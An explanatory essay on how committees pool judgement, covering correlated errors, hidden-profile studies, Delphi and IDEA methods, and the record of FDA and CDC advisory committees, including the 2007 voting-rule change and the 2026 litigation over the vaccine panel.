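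Members of a health technology committee all read the same dossier. Suppose the dossier points to the right answer 80% of the time and each of eleven members independently interprets it correctly 70% of the time. The majority interprets it correctly 92% of the time, so it reaches the right answer in 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.08, or about 75%, of cases. (The second term covers cases in which the majority reaches the right answer by misreading a misleading dossier.) A bigger committee would interpret the dossier more reliably, but it could not be right more than 80% of the time.

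The same limit applies to numerical estimates, such as how many years a drug keeps working. Let σ² be the variance of one member's error and ρ the correlation between any two members' errors. The mean of n estimates then has an error variance of

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

On the left, nσ² comes from the members' individual errors, and n(n − 1)ρσ² comes from the errors that pairs of members share. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero, but ρ does not change.

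| Members | Variance left if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 11 | 9% | 27% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 51% |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging eleven members' estimates leaves 55% of one member's error variance, slightly more than the 50% left by averaging two independent estimates. Adding more members cannot reduce this below 50%. If a company's model wrongly assumes that a drug protects patients for life and every member accepts this, averaging their estimates will not remove the mistake, but discussion might if one member knows a reason to doubt the assumption.

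### What talk can add, and what it can spoil

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people decide whether a suspect is guilty. All of them know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each person has more evidence for guilt than against it, so all three vote guilty. If they talk first, they learn that there are three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones, and they may acquit. No way of counting the votes can produce that result, because the votes do not show that each person knows a different exonerating fact.

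Discussion can also expose errors. If only one member of an eleven-person committee, a statistician, notices that a company has counted some patients twice, the other ten could outvote the statistician if nobody spoke before the vote. In a meeting, the statistician can point out the error, and the others can check the table and change their minds.

But discussion can also make votes less independent. In the earlier example, eleven voters are each right 70% of the time. If they speak in turn and everyone copies the first speaker, the committee is unanimous but still right only 70% of the time. If the first three decide independently and the other eight follow the majority of those three, the committee is right 78% of the time, compared with 92% if all eleven vote independently. Following earlier speakers instead of one's own information is called herding, and the FDA tries to limit it by having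 panel members vote simultaneously. An outsider who sees a lopsided vote may think it reflects eleven independent opinions when it reflects only one or three.

### Facts that stay with one member

Psychologists call a case like the suspect's a hidden profile, because the best answer emerges only when people combine their separate facts. To test whether groups do this, Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attractive characteristics, while B and C had four each. All three had four unattractive ones.

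In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, with a different two for each member. In some of these groups, all the descriptions favoured B. In the rest, two members read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C. The members of every group still had all the facts between them, and the instructions warned the students that others might know things they did not.

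| | Everyone read everything | Facts split, favouring B | Facts split, favouring B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Discussion moved the students towards the best candidate, A, when they all had the full information, but slightly away from A when the facts were split among them. Stasser and Titus had expected groups whose members disagreed about B and C to search harder and discover A's merits, but these groups did no better. Only seven of the 38 groups with split facts chose A, and each of the seven included at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

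This happens partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, students in the groups with split facts remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

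*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had them all. The experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* showed that paying people for good choices does not solve this problem.

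*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of almost 4,800 groups. Groups performed better when members shared facts that only they knew (a correlation of 0.50 with performance). General openness, such as keeping one another up to date, had a weaker correlation with performance (0.32). Some of the link may exist because capable groups are better at both sharing information and performing the task. In the eight studies that measured performance objectively, for example by profits or a simulation score, the correlation between sharing of either kind and performance was only 0.21.

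They also found that groups shared more information when their members were similar to one another, and when more of the members could have found the answer alone. Groups of dissimilar specialists shared less, although they have the most to gain from pooling what they know. Health technology committees bring together specialists of this kind.

A chair can encourage members to share information by structuring the discussion. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more in structured discussions, for instance when researchers told members to go through all the information before deciding. Groups also shared more when the task had a demonstrably correct answer. "How long will this drug's effect last?" is closer to such a task than "Is this drug good value?", which is a reason to discuss the two separately.

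Sharing every fact may still not be enough for a group to judge well. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates and then a written discussion that contained all the facts. The participants hardly ever found the best candidate, even though there was no group to conform to. They had formed a preference from their partial information and judged the new facts in light of it.

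Hidden-profile experiments are a harsh test because the researchers arrange the facts so that most members start out wrong. In real committees, the facts that only some members know will often support the same conclusion as the dossier, so it matters little if some are never mentioned. The experiments show how groups fail when they most need to talk, but they don't measure how common those cases are.

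### Students run an economy

Experiments on monetary policy tested groups under more ordinary conditions, because every player saw the same data. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) had 100 Princeton students set interest rates for a simulated economy. Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, believed that committees were slow to act.

Each game lasted 20 imaginary quarters. At some point in the first ten, demand rose or fell permanently, and the players had to detect the change among random fluctuations and respond. They lost points whenever unemployment strayed from 5% or inflation from 2%:

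score = 100 − 10 × |unemployment − 5| − 10 × |inflation − 2|.

For example, if unemployment was 5.8% and inflation was 3%, the score for that quarter was 100 − 8 − 10 = 82. Each change in the interest rate also lowered the score slightly. Players played alone, then in groups of five that could talk freely, then alone again and in groups again.

Groups scored 88.3 on average and individuals 85.3. Individuals' first change to the interest rate was in the wrong direction in 15.7% of games, compared with 9.5% for groups. Groups did not wait for more data than individuals before acting, which surprised Blinder and Morgan. Requiring unanimity rather than a majority also made no difference. In a companion experiment, in which students guessed the mix of coloured balls in an urn, once three or four members agreed, the last one or two usually went along with them.

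Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the monetary experiment with 252 students at Berkeley and found a larger gap between groups and individuals, 86.6 against 81.1. After an adjustment for members' ability, groups of eight beat groups of four by only 1.3 points, about what one would expect if people who look at the same data make similar errors. In some groups, the member who had scored highest alone was made leader, could break ties and earned double. These groups did no better than those without a leader.

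These results do not show that talking helped. A group might have done just as well by setting the median of its five members' preferred interest rates without discussion. Blinder and Morgan could not predict a group's score well from its members' average, median or best solo score. But they had only 20 groups at Princeton, and the median member's solo score is not the same as the score that the median interest rate would earn.

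Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran an experiment that separates the two. They put 170 students at the London School of Economics into 34 committees of five. Each member entered an interest rate, and the computer applied the median. Every committee played four rounds in which members could talk and four in which they could not, in random order. In the silent rounds, members still saw one another's anonymous votes after each period.

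Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41 on a scoring scale that penalized errors more heavily than Blinder and Morgan's. A nearly ideal rule, based on full knowledge of the model, scored 85. Committees that could talk scored 67 and silent ones 69, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Lombardelli and colleagues concluded that members learned from watching each other's votes, because committees scored about 13 points more than their median member did when playing alone afterwards, so the gain could not come just from outvoting bad players. But it could still come from aggregation. Suppose three players each choose one bad rate, each in a different quarter. The median of their choices is still right in all three quarters, so a committee can beat its median player even if nobody learns anything.

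The students in this experiment had no private information to share and, unlike the Federal Reserve's real committee, no staff forecast to improve on. Some committees talked only about which rate to set, while others discussed how the economy might work. The result is good evidence that unguided discussion adds little when everyone has the same information, but weak evidence about a committee whose members have different training.

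### Delphi

Researchers have designed several procedures to let people exchange reasons without copying each other. The oldest is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A facilitator sends questions to a group of experts, who answer separately and anonymously. The facilitator then returns a summary of the answers, often with the reasons given, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the facilitator takes the median or mean of the final answers.

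Suppose five experts estimate how long a drug's effect lasts, and the true answer is 6 years. Their first estimates are 5, 6, 10, 12 and 15 years, so the median is 10. The two with the lowest estimates know of relevant follow-up data and don't change their answers. The other three were guessing, and after reading about the data they revise their estimates to 7, 8 and 9. The median drops to 7.

Delphi improves a group's judgement only if the people who know least change their answers most. If all five had instead moved halfway towards the median, without learning why anyone disagreed, their answers would have been 7.5, 8, 10, 11 and 12.5. The median would still have been 10, but the group would have looked more certain.

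The Delphi technique often seems to improve a group's judgement. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments and counted 12 in which Delphi was more accurate than an average of separate opinions, two in which it was less accurate and two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate five times, less accurate once and tied twice. They found no consistent evidence that it outperforms other structured procedures. These counts also don't show how large the gains were.

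### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates but adds open discussion. Each member studies the question alone and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. The facilitator then shows everyone all the estimates without names. Members discuss why their estimates differ, what evidence they used and whether they understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

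The first estimate protects members from herding, because everyone writes down an opinion before anyone speaks. But writing it down could also strengthen an early preference, and Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants did badly because they judged new facts in the light of such a preference. Asking for a range instead of a verdict may help, since a member can move within a range without admitting a mistake.

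Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always better than the individual ones, and estimates improved from the first round to the second.

The repliCATS project used the protocol to predict which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle et al., 2023), five groups of five people assessed 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The participants classified 84% correctly, but with only 25 claims, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%.

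*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2024) reported less encouraging results from a later test, which compared predictions with 29 new replications. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did somewhat better than a coin toss. The claims came from hurried research in a new field, where even experienced people had little information to rely on. A committee that judges a new kind of technology may be more like these participants than those in the earlier test.

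### Weighting people by their record

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight, although some experts are much better than others. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* cites research on perception in which pairs of people with similar ability gained from deciding together, but pairs with unequal ability did worse than their better member alone.

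Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that tests experts before combining their judgements. The analyst asks them perhaps ten questions from their field whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analyst then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the truth falls inside the ranges about as often as it should. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, because very wide ranges make it easier to capture the truth. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy is too low get no weight. The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

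Suppose one expert's ranges contain the truth in nine of ten test questions, and another's in only four. The second expert is badly overconfident and will have almost no influence, even if they have a more senior title and give ranges half as wide.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 applications. In 32 of them, weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally, but that comparison used the same questions to set and judge the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on some questions and judged them on others, performance weights still won in 26 applications on a score that combined statistical accuracy with the narrowness of the experts' ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone, so someone who fears overconfidence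 more than vagueness could reasonably keep them.

The method also depends on test questions that resemble the real question. An expert who knows last year's hospital admissions precisely may be no better than others at predicting a drug's effect ten years from now.

### Is it only averaging?

Many of these successes consist of a group beating its individual members, and a group's average can hardly fail to do that. For any set of estimates,

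average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates.

If two people estimate 4 and 10 and the truth is 6, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean estimate is 7, with a squared error of 1, and the variance of the two estimates is 9. The average squared error always equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance. Because the variance can't be negative, the mean is always at least as accurate by this measure as the members are on average. The pooled estimates for the Great Barrier Reef would therefore have met this standard without any discussion. To establish that discussion helped, researchers have to show that the group's estimate after discussion is more accurate than the average of its members' first private estimates.

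Studies disagree about whether discussion makes a group's judgement more accurate. Lombardelli and colleagues found no gain from talk, while most of the experiments in Rowe and Wright's review found a gain from Delphi. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) gave 227 people ten factual questions on which nobody had special knowledge. Delphi was more accurate than the average of the first estimates. In nominal groups, people estimate alone, discuss and then estimate again, much as in IDEA. Their discussion improved little on the average of their first estimates. Overall, there was no significant difference in accuracy between ordinary meetings and the structured methods.

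*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) reports the strongest result in favour of discussion. Members of a live audience of 5,180 answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Four groups contain only 20 people, so averaging alone cannot explain the gain. Discussion may help because somebody remembers a useful comparison or notices that a figure is absurd, and the others can recognise a good argument.

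The groups in that experiment did not hear each other, so a mistake that dominated one discussion could not spread to the others. A committee of fifteen could do the same by splitting into three groups to discuss a question, then averaging their answers. But all three groups would still read the same dossier, so they would need members who know something that is not in it.

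## What does the record of US drug and vaccine advisory committees show?

Experiments on group judgement mostly use students or volunteers, who lose little if they are wrong. The committees that advise the FDA consist of specialists who judge real products, and the agency publishes transcripts of their meetings. In 2007 the FDA changed how all of these committees vote, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare two voting procedures outside a laboratory.

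### The day of a meeting

The FDA decides many applications without a committee and convenes one when the evidence is complicated or inconclusive. A committee typically has nine permanent members, and the agency adds temporary members who know the disease or the technology. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, at which half of the voting members were temporary.

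Before the meeting, members receive briefing papers from the company and from the FDA's staff, which cover trial results, the proposed label and plans for monitoring the product after approval. The FDA writes the questions that members vote on, usually about whether the product works, whether it is safe and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Most meetings last a whole day. The company presents its case, the FDA's reviewers present theirs, and the members question both. Many meetings include a public hearing at which patients and others can speak. The members then discuss each question and vote on it.

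Under the FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the chair should bring out every member's concerns before the vote, and nobody should discuss the meaning of the question during it. Members all vote at once, usually by pressing a button. After the count, someone reads out each member's name and vote, and members can explain their reasons. The FDA generally avoids secret ballots because it wants to link each opinion to the expert who holds it.

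### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until August 2007, committee members voted aloud one after another, starting with someone the chair picked, and each gave reasons before the next member voted. The FDA worried that later voters would follow earlier ones, especially in front of a passionate audience.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (*Management Science*) compares meetings before and after the switch, using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 at which committees held 1,091 votes on drugs or medical devices. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old rule and 26% under the new one. After allowing for changes in the products and in committee membership, the researchers estimate that the new rule itself reduced unanimity from 45% to 32%. Such a change can affect the final decision, because the FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations but only 82%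 of majority ones.

Discussions also ranged more widely after the switch. The researchers used software that places each word at a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. Words from a discussion of heart rhythm, trial design and what patients will do at home are more spread out than words from a discussion of a single survival curve. After the switch, the variance of the words grew by an average of 3.3% per dimension. Members also shared the talking time more evenly, and the proportion of questions that they addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

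The researchers attribute this to incentives. Members who all vote at the same time, by pressing a button, need to find out beforehand what the others know, so they have more reason to speak during the discussion than members who expect to hear several colleagues explain their votes first.

### Did the recommendations get better?

To judge accuracy, the researchers followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as a mistake if the drug later left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective, or if the FDA gave it a new or stronger boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

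| Event after approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of the drugs they reviewed before the switch and 72% afterwards, so they did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs.

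However, eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out chance. If the voting rule made no difference and the withdrawals were spread at random across the 215 drugs, at least six would be among the 70 earlier drugs about one time in ten.

The earlier drugs have also had more time to be withdrawn. If every drug had a 0.5% chance of withdrawal each year, whatever the voting rule, 8.6% of the earlier drugs would be withdrawn over 18 years of follow-up and 4.4% of the later ones over 9 years. That difference is close to the one in the table.

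The study deals with this by estimating the risk of each event over time among drugs still under observation. The estimated risk of withdrawal under the new rule was about a quarter of its previous level, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The risk of a stronger boxed warning was almost five times as high, also with a very wide margin of error. Only the drop in first boxed warnings, estimated at 94%, was statistically significant. A drop that large is hard to believe of a change in voting procedure, and its exact size is unreliable because the model has more than a dozen control variables and only 20 warnings.

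The drop in first boxed warnings may have another cause. From the day of approval, 27 of the 70 earlier drugs (39%) carried a boxed warning, compared with 77 of the 145 later ones (53%). If the FDA puts a warning on more of the risky drugs at approval, fewer of the rest will need one later. The committees may have become better at spotting risks, as the researchers believe, or the agency's own reviewers may have become more cautious.

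All the committees switched on the same day, so there is no control group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same years. The findings on votes and discussion held up when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, compared meetings with the same chair, or compared committees with mostly the same members. The new rule therefore probably changed how committees talked and voted. The evidence that it made their recommendations more accurate is much weaker, and that evidence concerns only wrong approvals.

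### Herding or a better discussion

The FDA changed the voting rule because of concerns about herding, and Newham and Midjord had earlier used the same change to look for it. In their explanation, members under the old rule disagreed in private, but later voters went along with earlier ones. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* instead attributes a little over half of the drop in unanimity to wider discussion, and finds no statistically significant effect of the voting rule beyond that.

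This does not rule out herding. Wider discussion explains only slightly more than half of the drop, and the margin of error on the rest includes both no herding and a lot of it. Discussions also widened at the same time as the new rule began, so anything else that widened them, such as harder applications, would produce the same pattern.

Both explanations favour simultaneous voting, but they differ on when members need to know about it. If the only problem is that members copy each other's votes, the chair could announce the method just before the vote, but if the method affects how hard members work in the discussion, they have to know from the start. The FDA could test which explanation is right by telling some committees about the method in the morning and others only after the discussion.

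Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of order. Members still speak one at a time in the discussion, and a committee that votes on several questions sees the first result before it votes on the next. The researchers got similar results when they left out every vote after the first and, separately, when they left out 23 meetings at which members voted by show of hands and could see their neighbours' votes. These comparisons don't test whether seating or speaking order matters.

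### Inferring the right answer from what people say

Withdrawals and warnings reveal only some of the wrong approvals and none of the wrong rejections. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) tried to estimate how often committees are right, both when they recommend approval and when they recommend rejection. They used 803 votes from 361 meetings between 2007 and 2020. They had no data on what later happened to patients, so they used a model to infer the right answer from the meeting itself.

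They trained an algorithm on the explanations members give after a vote, to find the words and word pairs that tend to go with a yes or a no. They then divided everything the company's and the FDA's presenters said into blocks of 300 terms and scored each block with the algorithm. A high score means the presenter's language resembled the reasons members give for voting yes.

The model assumes that each product either deserves approval or does not, and that the scores vary around a higher average if it does. Canen and Iaryczower estimated the two averages that best fitted each committee's meetings. For the cancer committee they were 0.53 and 0.23, and the scores of individual blocks varied around them with a standard deviation of 0.47. After each block, the members in the model update their belief that the product deserves approval. In log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the change is

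(0.53 − 0.23) / 0.47² × (score − 0.38)

where 0.38 is halfway between the two averages. A block with a score of 0.6 adds about 0.3, which takes a member from 50% to about 57%. Ten such blocks in a row take the same member to about 95%.

Each member votes yes if the final probability is above a personal threshold, which Canen and Iaryczower estimated from the actual votes. They also inferred from the length of the discussions that, in 14 of the 15 committees, members kept asking questions until everyone was ready to stop. From all this, they calculated how often each committee would approve the products that deserve it and reject those that don't.

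Seven of the fifteen committees, including those for cancer and medical devices, would be right more than 80% of the time. Four would be right less than half the time: the committees for antimicrobial drugs, for hormone and metabolic drugs, and for heart and kidney drugs, and a group of small committees combined for the analysis. The heart and kidney committee rejects nearly all the products it should, but also many that it should approve. The other three approve nearly all the products they should, but also many that they should reject.

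Canen and Iaryczower attribute the four low scores almost entirely to the members' thresholds, not to poor information. Members who consider a wrong rejection much worse than a wrong approval will deliberately approve many doubtful products, and a score that counts both mistakes equally will make them look like bad judges. The effect is largest when most products don't deserve approval. Canen and Iaryczower estimate from their model that only 16% of antimicrobial products do. A committee that approves 98% of the deserving products and rejects 30% of the rest would be right in 41% of cases (0.16 × 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.30).

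But that 16% has a standard error of 38 percentage points, so the true share could be almost anything. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the votes, because the antimicrobial committee supported approval on 70% of its questions. Its members may be very lenient, or the algorithm may score the language of antimicrobial drug trials too low. The model cannot separate these explanations, because it treats any gap between the scores and the votes as a difference in preferences.

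Canen and Iaryczower found that members were only slightly more likely to vote yes when the model gave a higher probability. When the model's probability rose from 50% to near certainty (10 units of log odds), the chance of a yes vote rose by about four percentage points. This could mean that members made surprisingly little use of the evidence, but it seems at least as likely that the scores leave out much of what persuades them.

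In the model, allowing almost no time for discussion lowered the chance of a correct recommendation by more than ten percentage points in eight committees, and halving the time generally made recommendations worse too. Members already have the briefing papers, so the loss comes from what they would have learned at the meeting. Answers to questions were more informative than prepared presentations and more often unfavourable to the product, probably because presenters have less control over the subject.

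This result depends on treating every block of speech as new, independent evidence. Ten answers about one trial all share the trial's flaws, so real members probably learn less from a long session than the model implies. The study also doesn't show that members learn from each other. In its model, members have no private knowledge to share, and what the study calls deliberation is mainly members questioning the company and the FDA.

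Other changes mattered less. Letting a simple majority end the discussion usually lowered accuracy a little, and replacing the members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions often raised it a little. Members varied much less from one another on the same question than the same committee varied from case to case.

### Ties to industry

The experts who know most about a drug have often worked with the company that makes it, which gives them a reason to favour it. By 2014 Congress had relaxed the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA committees, but *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) noted continuing concern about how these ties affect drug approvals.

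*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that discussions ranged more widely when members had larger declared conflicts of interest. The researchers suggest that the FDA makes exceptions for such people because they have rare expertise. Larger conflicts were not clearly associated with unanimity. The wider discussions are a reason not to exclude everyone with conflicts, but they do not show that these members voted impartially, since a biased expert can also raise new topics.

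To detect bias, researchers must compare how members with and without ties vote on the same product. Canen and Iaryczower describe the findings of one such study, by Cooper and Golec, as mixed. Even if one or two members were biased, this would seldom change the recommendation, because on average 86% of voters are on the winning side. It would matter more in a close vote, or if those members persuaded others during the discussion.

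Conflicts of interest are still an issue. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced limits on drug company employees serving as committee members, BioSpace reported. Conflicts can also arise from ties other than those to drug companies. In July 2026, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, the agency's own staff raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the panel on peptides met.

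### How often the FDA agrees

Several studies have counted how often the FDA follows its advisory committees' recommendations. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found agreement in 78% of 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found agreement in 88% of 298 decisions on votes from 2010 to 2021.

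The two studies seem to contradict each other on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it disagrees with them. Zhang and colleagues found that it was stricter in three-quarters of such cases, while Daval and colleagues found that it was usually more lenient. By November 2022, it had approved 97% of the new drugs with a positive vote and 33% of those with a negative vote.

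The difference is mostly a matter of when the researchers looked. Zhang and colleagues checked what the FDA had done a year after the vote. Daval and colleagues checked at one year and again in November 2022, and their own figures for new drugs reverse between the two dates:

| Date of the check | Not approved despite a positive vote | Approved despite a negative vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 | 8 of 66 |
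| November 2022 | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After a year, the FDA looks stricter than its advisers in 22 cases and more lenient in 8. Later it looks stricter in 5 and more lenient in 20, because it has continued to approve both drugs its advisers supported and drugs they opposed. Similarly, the earlier study counted 48 new products as cases in which the FDA was stricter than its committee, but 29 of them later won approval, according to Brennan (2019), *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

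When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, the median delay was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. A company can finish another trial in 700 days, so many of these late approvals probably did not overrule the committee. The committee might have voted differently on the new data, but the FDA seldom asked it to vote again. Only eight of the 325 meetings with a regulatory vote returned to a question that a committee had voted on before, and in six of those the vote changed from no to yes.

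The FDA tended to be more lenient than its advisory committees on safety measures for drugs already on sale. Zhang and colleagues examined 27 meetings about such measures, and after 12 of them the FDA did not take the recommended action within a year.

High agreement may mean that the committees persuade the agency, but Daval and colleagues mention two other possibilities. Advisers may predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to get the answer it wants. It could do this because it writes the questions and chooses the temporary members. However, the majority of temporary members matched the FDA's decision in 88% of the 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021, and the majority of permanent members did in 81%, a difference that could easily be chance.

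### Should committees vote at all?

Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, wanted committees to spend less time voting and more time discussing. Vote counts leave out a lot. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that her study could not capture members' hesitation about their own votes. Harpreet Singh, the former FDA official who attended the camizestrant meeting in April 2026, told McKenzie that a more conceptual discussion could have helped with designing future trials.

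The main argument for voting, given in the FDA's 2008 guidance, is that every member answers the same question, so the agency learns where the whole committee stands. Without a vote, officials would have to summarise a day of discussion themselves, and could give more weight to the members who agreed with them.

A vote also makes it obvious when the FDA goes against its advisers. One committee voted almost unanimously against aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and the FDA approved it anyway. Daval and colleagues cite the resulting controversy as an example of how the FDA can damage its reputation by overruling experts without adequate justification. If the members had discussed the drug without voting, the FDA could more easily have described their views as divided.

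Abolishing votes might also make the discussion worse. If members ask each other more questions because they are about to vote without seeing anyone else's choice, they may ask fewer when no vote is coming. The FDA could keep the vote and lose less information by also having each member write down how likely they think the product is to work.

### Fewer meetings

The FDA has used its drug committees less and less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They also cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. One reason may be that companies and the agency both spend a lot of time preparing for a meeting.

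The number of meetings fell sharply in 2025. BioSpace reported that the investment bank Jefferies, which uses a narrower count, found seven, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. An agency insider described one of them, a May meeting on four cancer drugs, as chaotic, partly because a hiring freeze had prevented the FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases. In September George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs because he thought them redundant. He later appeared to soften this position, and he resigned in November.

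The FDA also held two "expert panels" that summer, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics complained that the panels were one-sided.

In 2025, the FDA disagreed with its advisers in three of seven cases. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Seven cases are too few to establish that the agency now disagrees more often. If the true rate were still the earlier 16%, three or more disagreements in seven would occur about 9% of the time.

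When a panel voted against camizestrant on 30 April 2026, it was the first drug committee to meet in nine months. The same day, the panel voted 7 to 1 in support of a new use of another AstraZeneca cancer drug, Truqap, as McKenzie reported. The meetings on peptides and RP1 followed in July. The agency still holds these meetings, but it decides which products get one.

### A vaccine committee that cannot meet

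The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises a different agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC usually follows its advice, and most private insurers have to cover the vaccines it recommends.

In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and chose new ones. He had called the old committee a "rubber stamp" for the industry. The new members declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines even for people at high risk, and voted to stop recommending most hepatitis B shots for newborns, according to AP's *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026). In January 2026 the government cut back the childhood vaccine schedule without a committee vote.

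The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule, 13 of the appointments and all the new committee's votes (American Academy of Pediatrics, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments*, 2026). Murphy wrote that only six of the 15 members seemed to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines" (quoted in Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, 2026).

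*A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (Your Local Epidemiologist, 2026), a newsletter that welcomed the ruling, explains the ruling's legal grounds. Federal law requires an advisory committee to have a fair balance of members, and Kennedy had replaced the whole committee in about two days without the usual vetting. He had also changed the schedule without consulting the committee, although several laws tie insurance coverage to its recommendations, and he had given no adequate reason for departing from the established process.

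The government replied that the committee was purely advisory and that Kennedy could change the vaccine schedule without it. If so, a health secretary who disagrees with the experts can overrule them. But replacing them lets the secretary present the same decision as expert advice, and leaves the public with no opposing committee vote to cite.

These objections concern how Kennedy chose the members and changed the schedule. The court did not measure whether the new committee predicted the effects of vaccines less accurately than the old one. Lack of relevant expertise is still a good reason to trust the new committee's factual judgements less. The old committee's record is not evidence that the new one is accurate, because a committee's accuracy depends on who sits on it. In Canen and Iaryczower's simulations, changing the members made little difference to an FDA committee, but the replacements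 were all government scientists or researchers from leading institutions.

The government appealed. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer argued that the committee could not meet because the judge might also block any new appointments (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The appeal judges had doubts about the original order, and one could not tell what legal authority it rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

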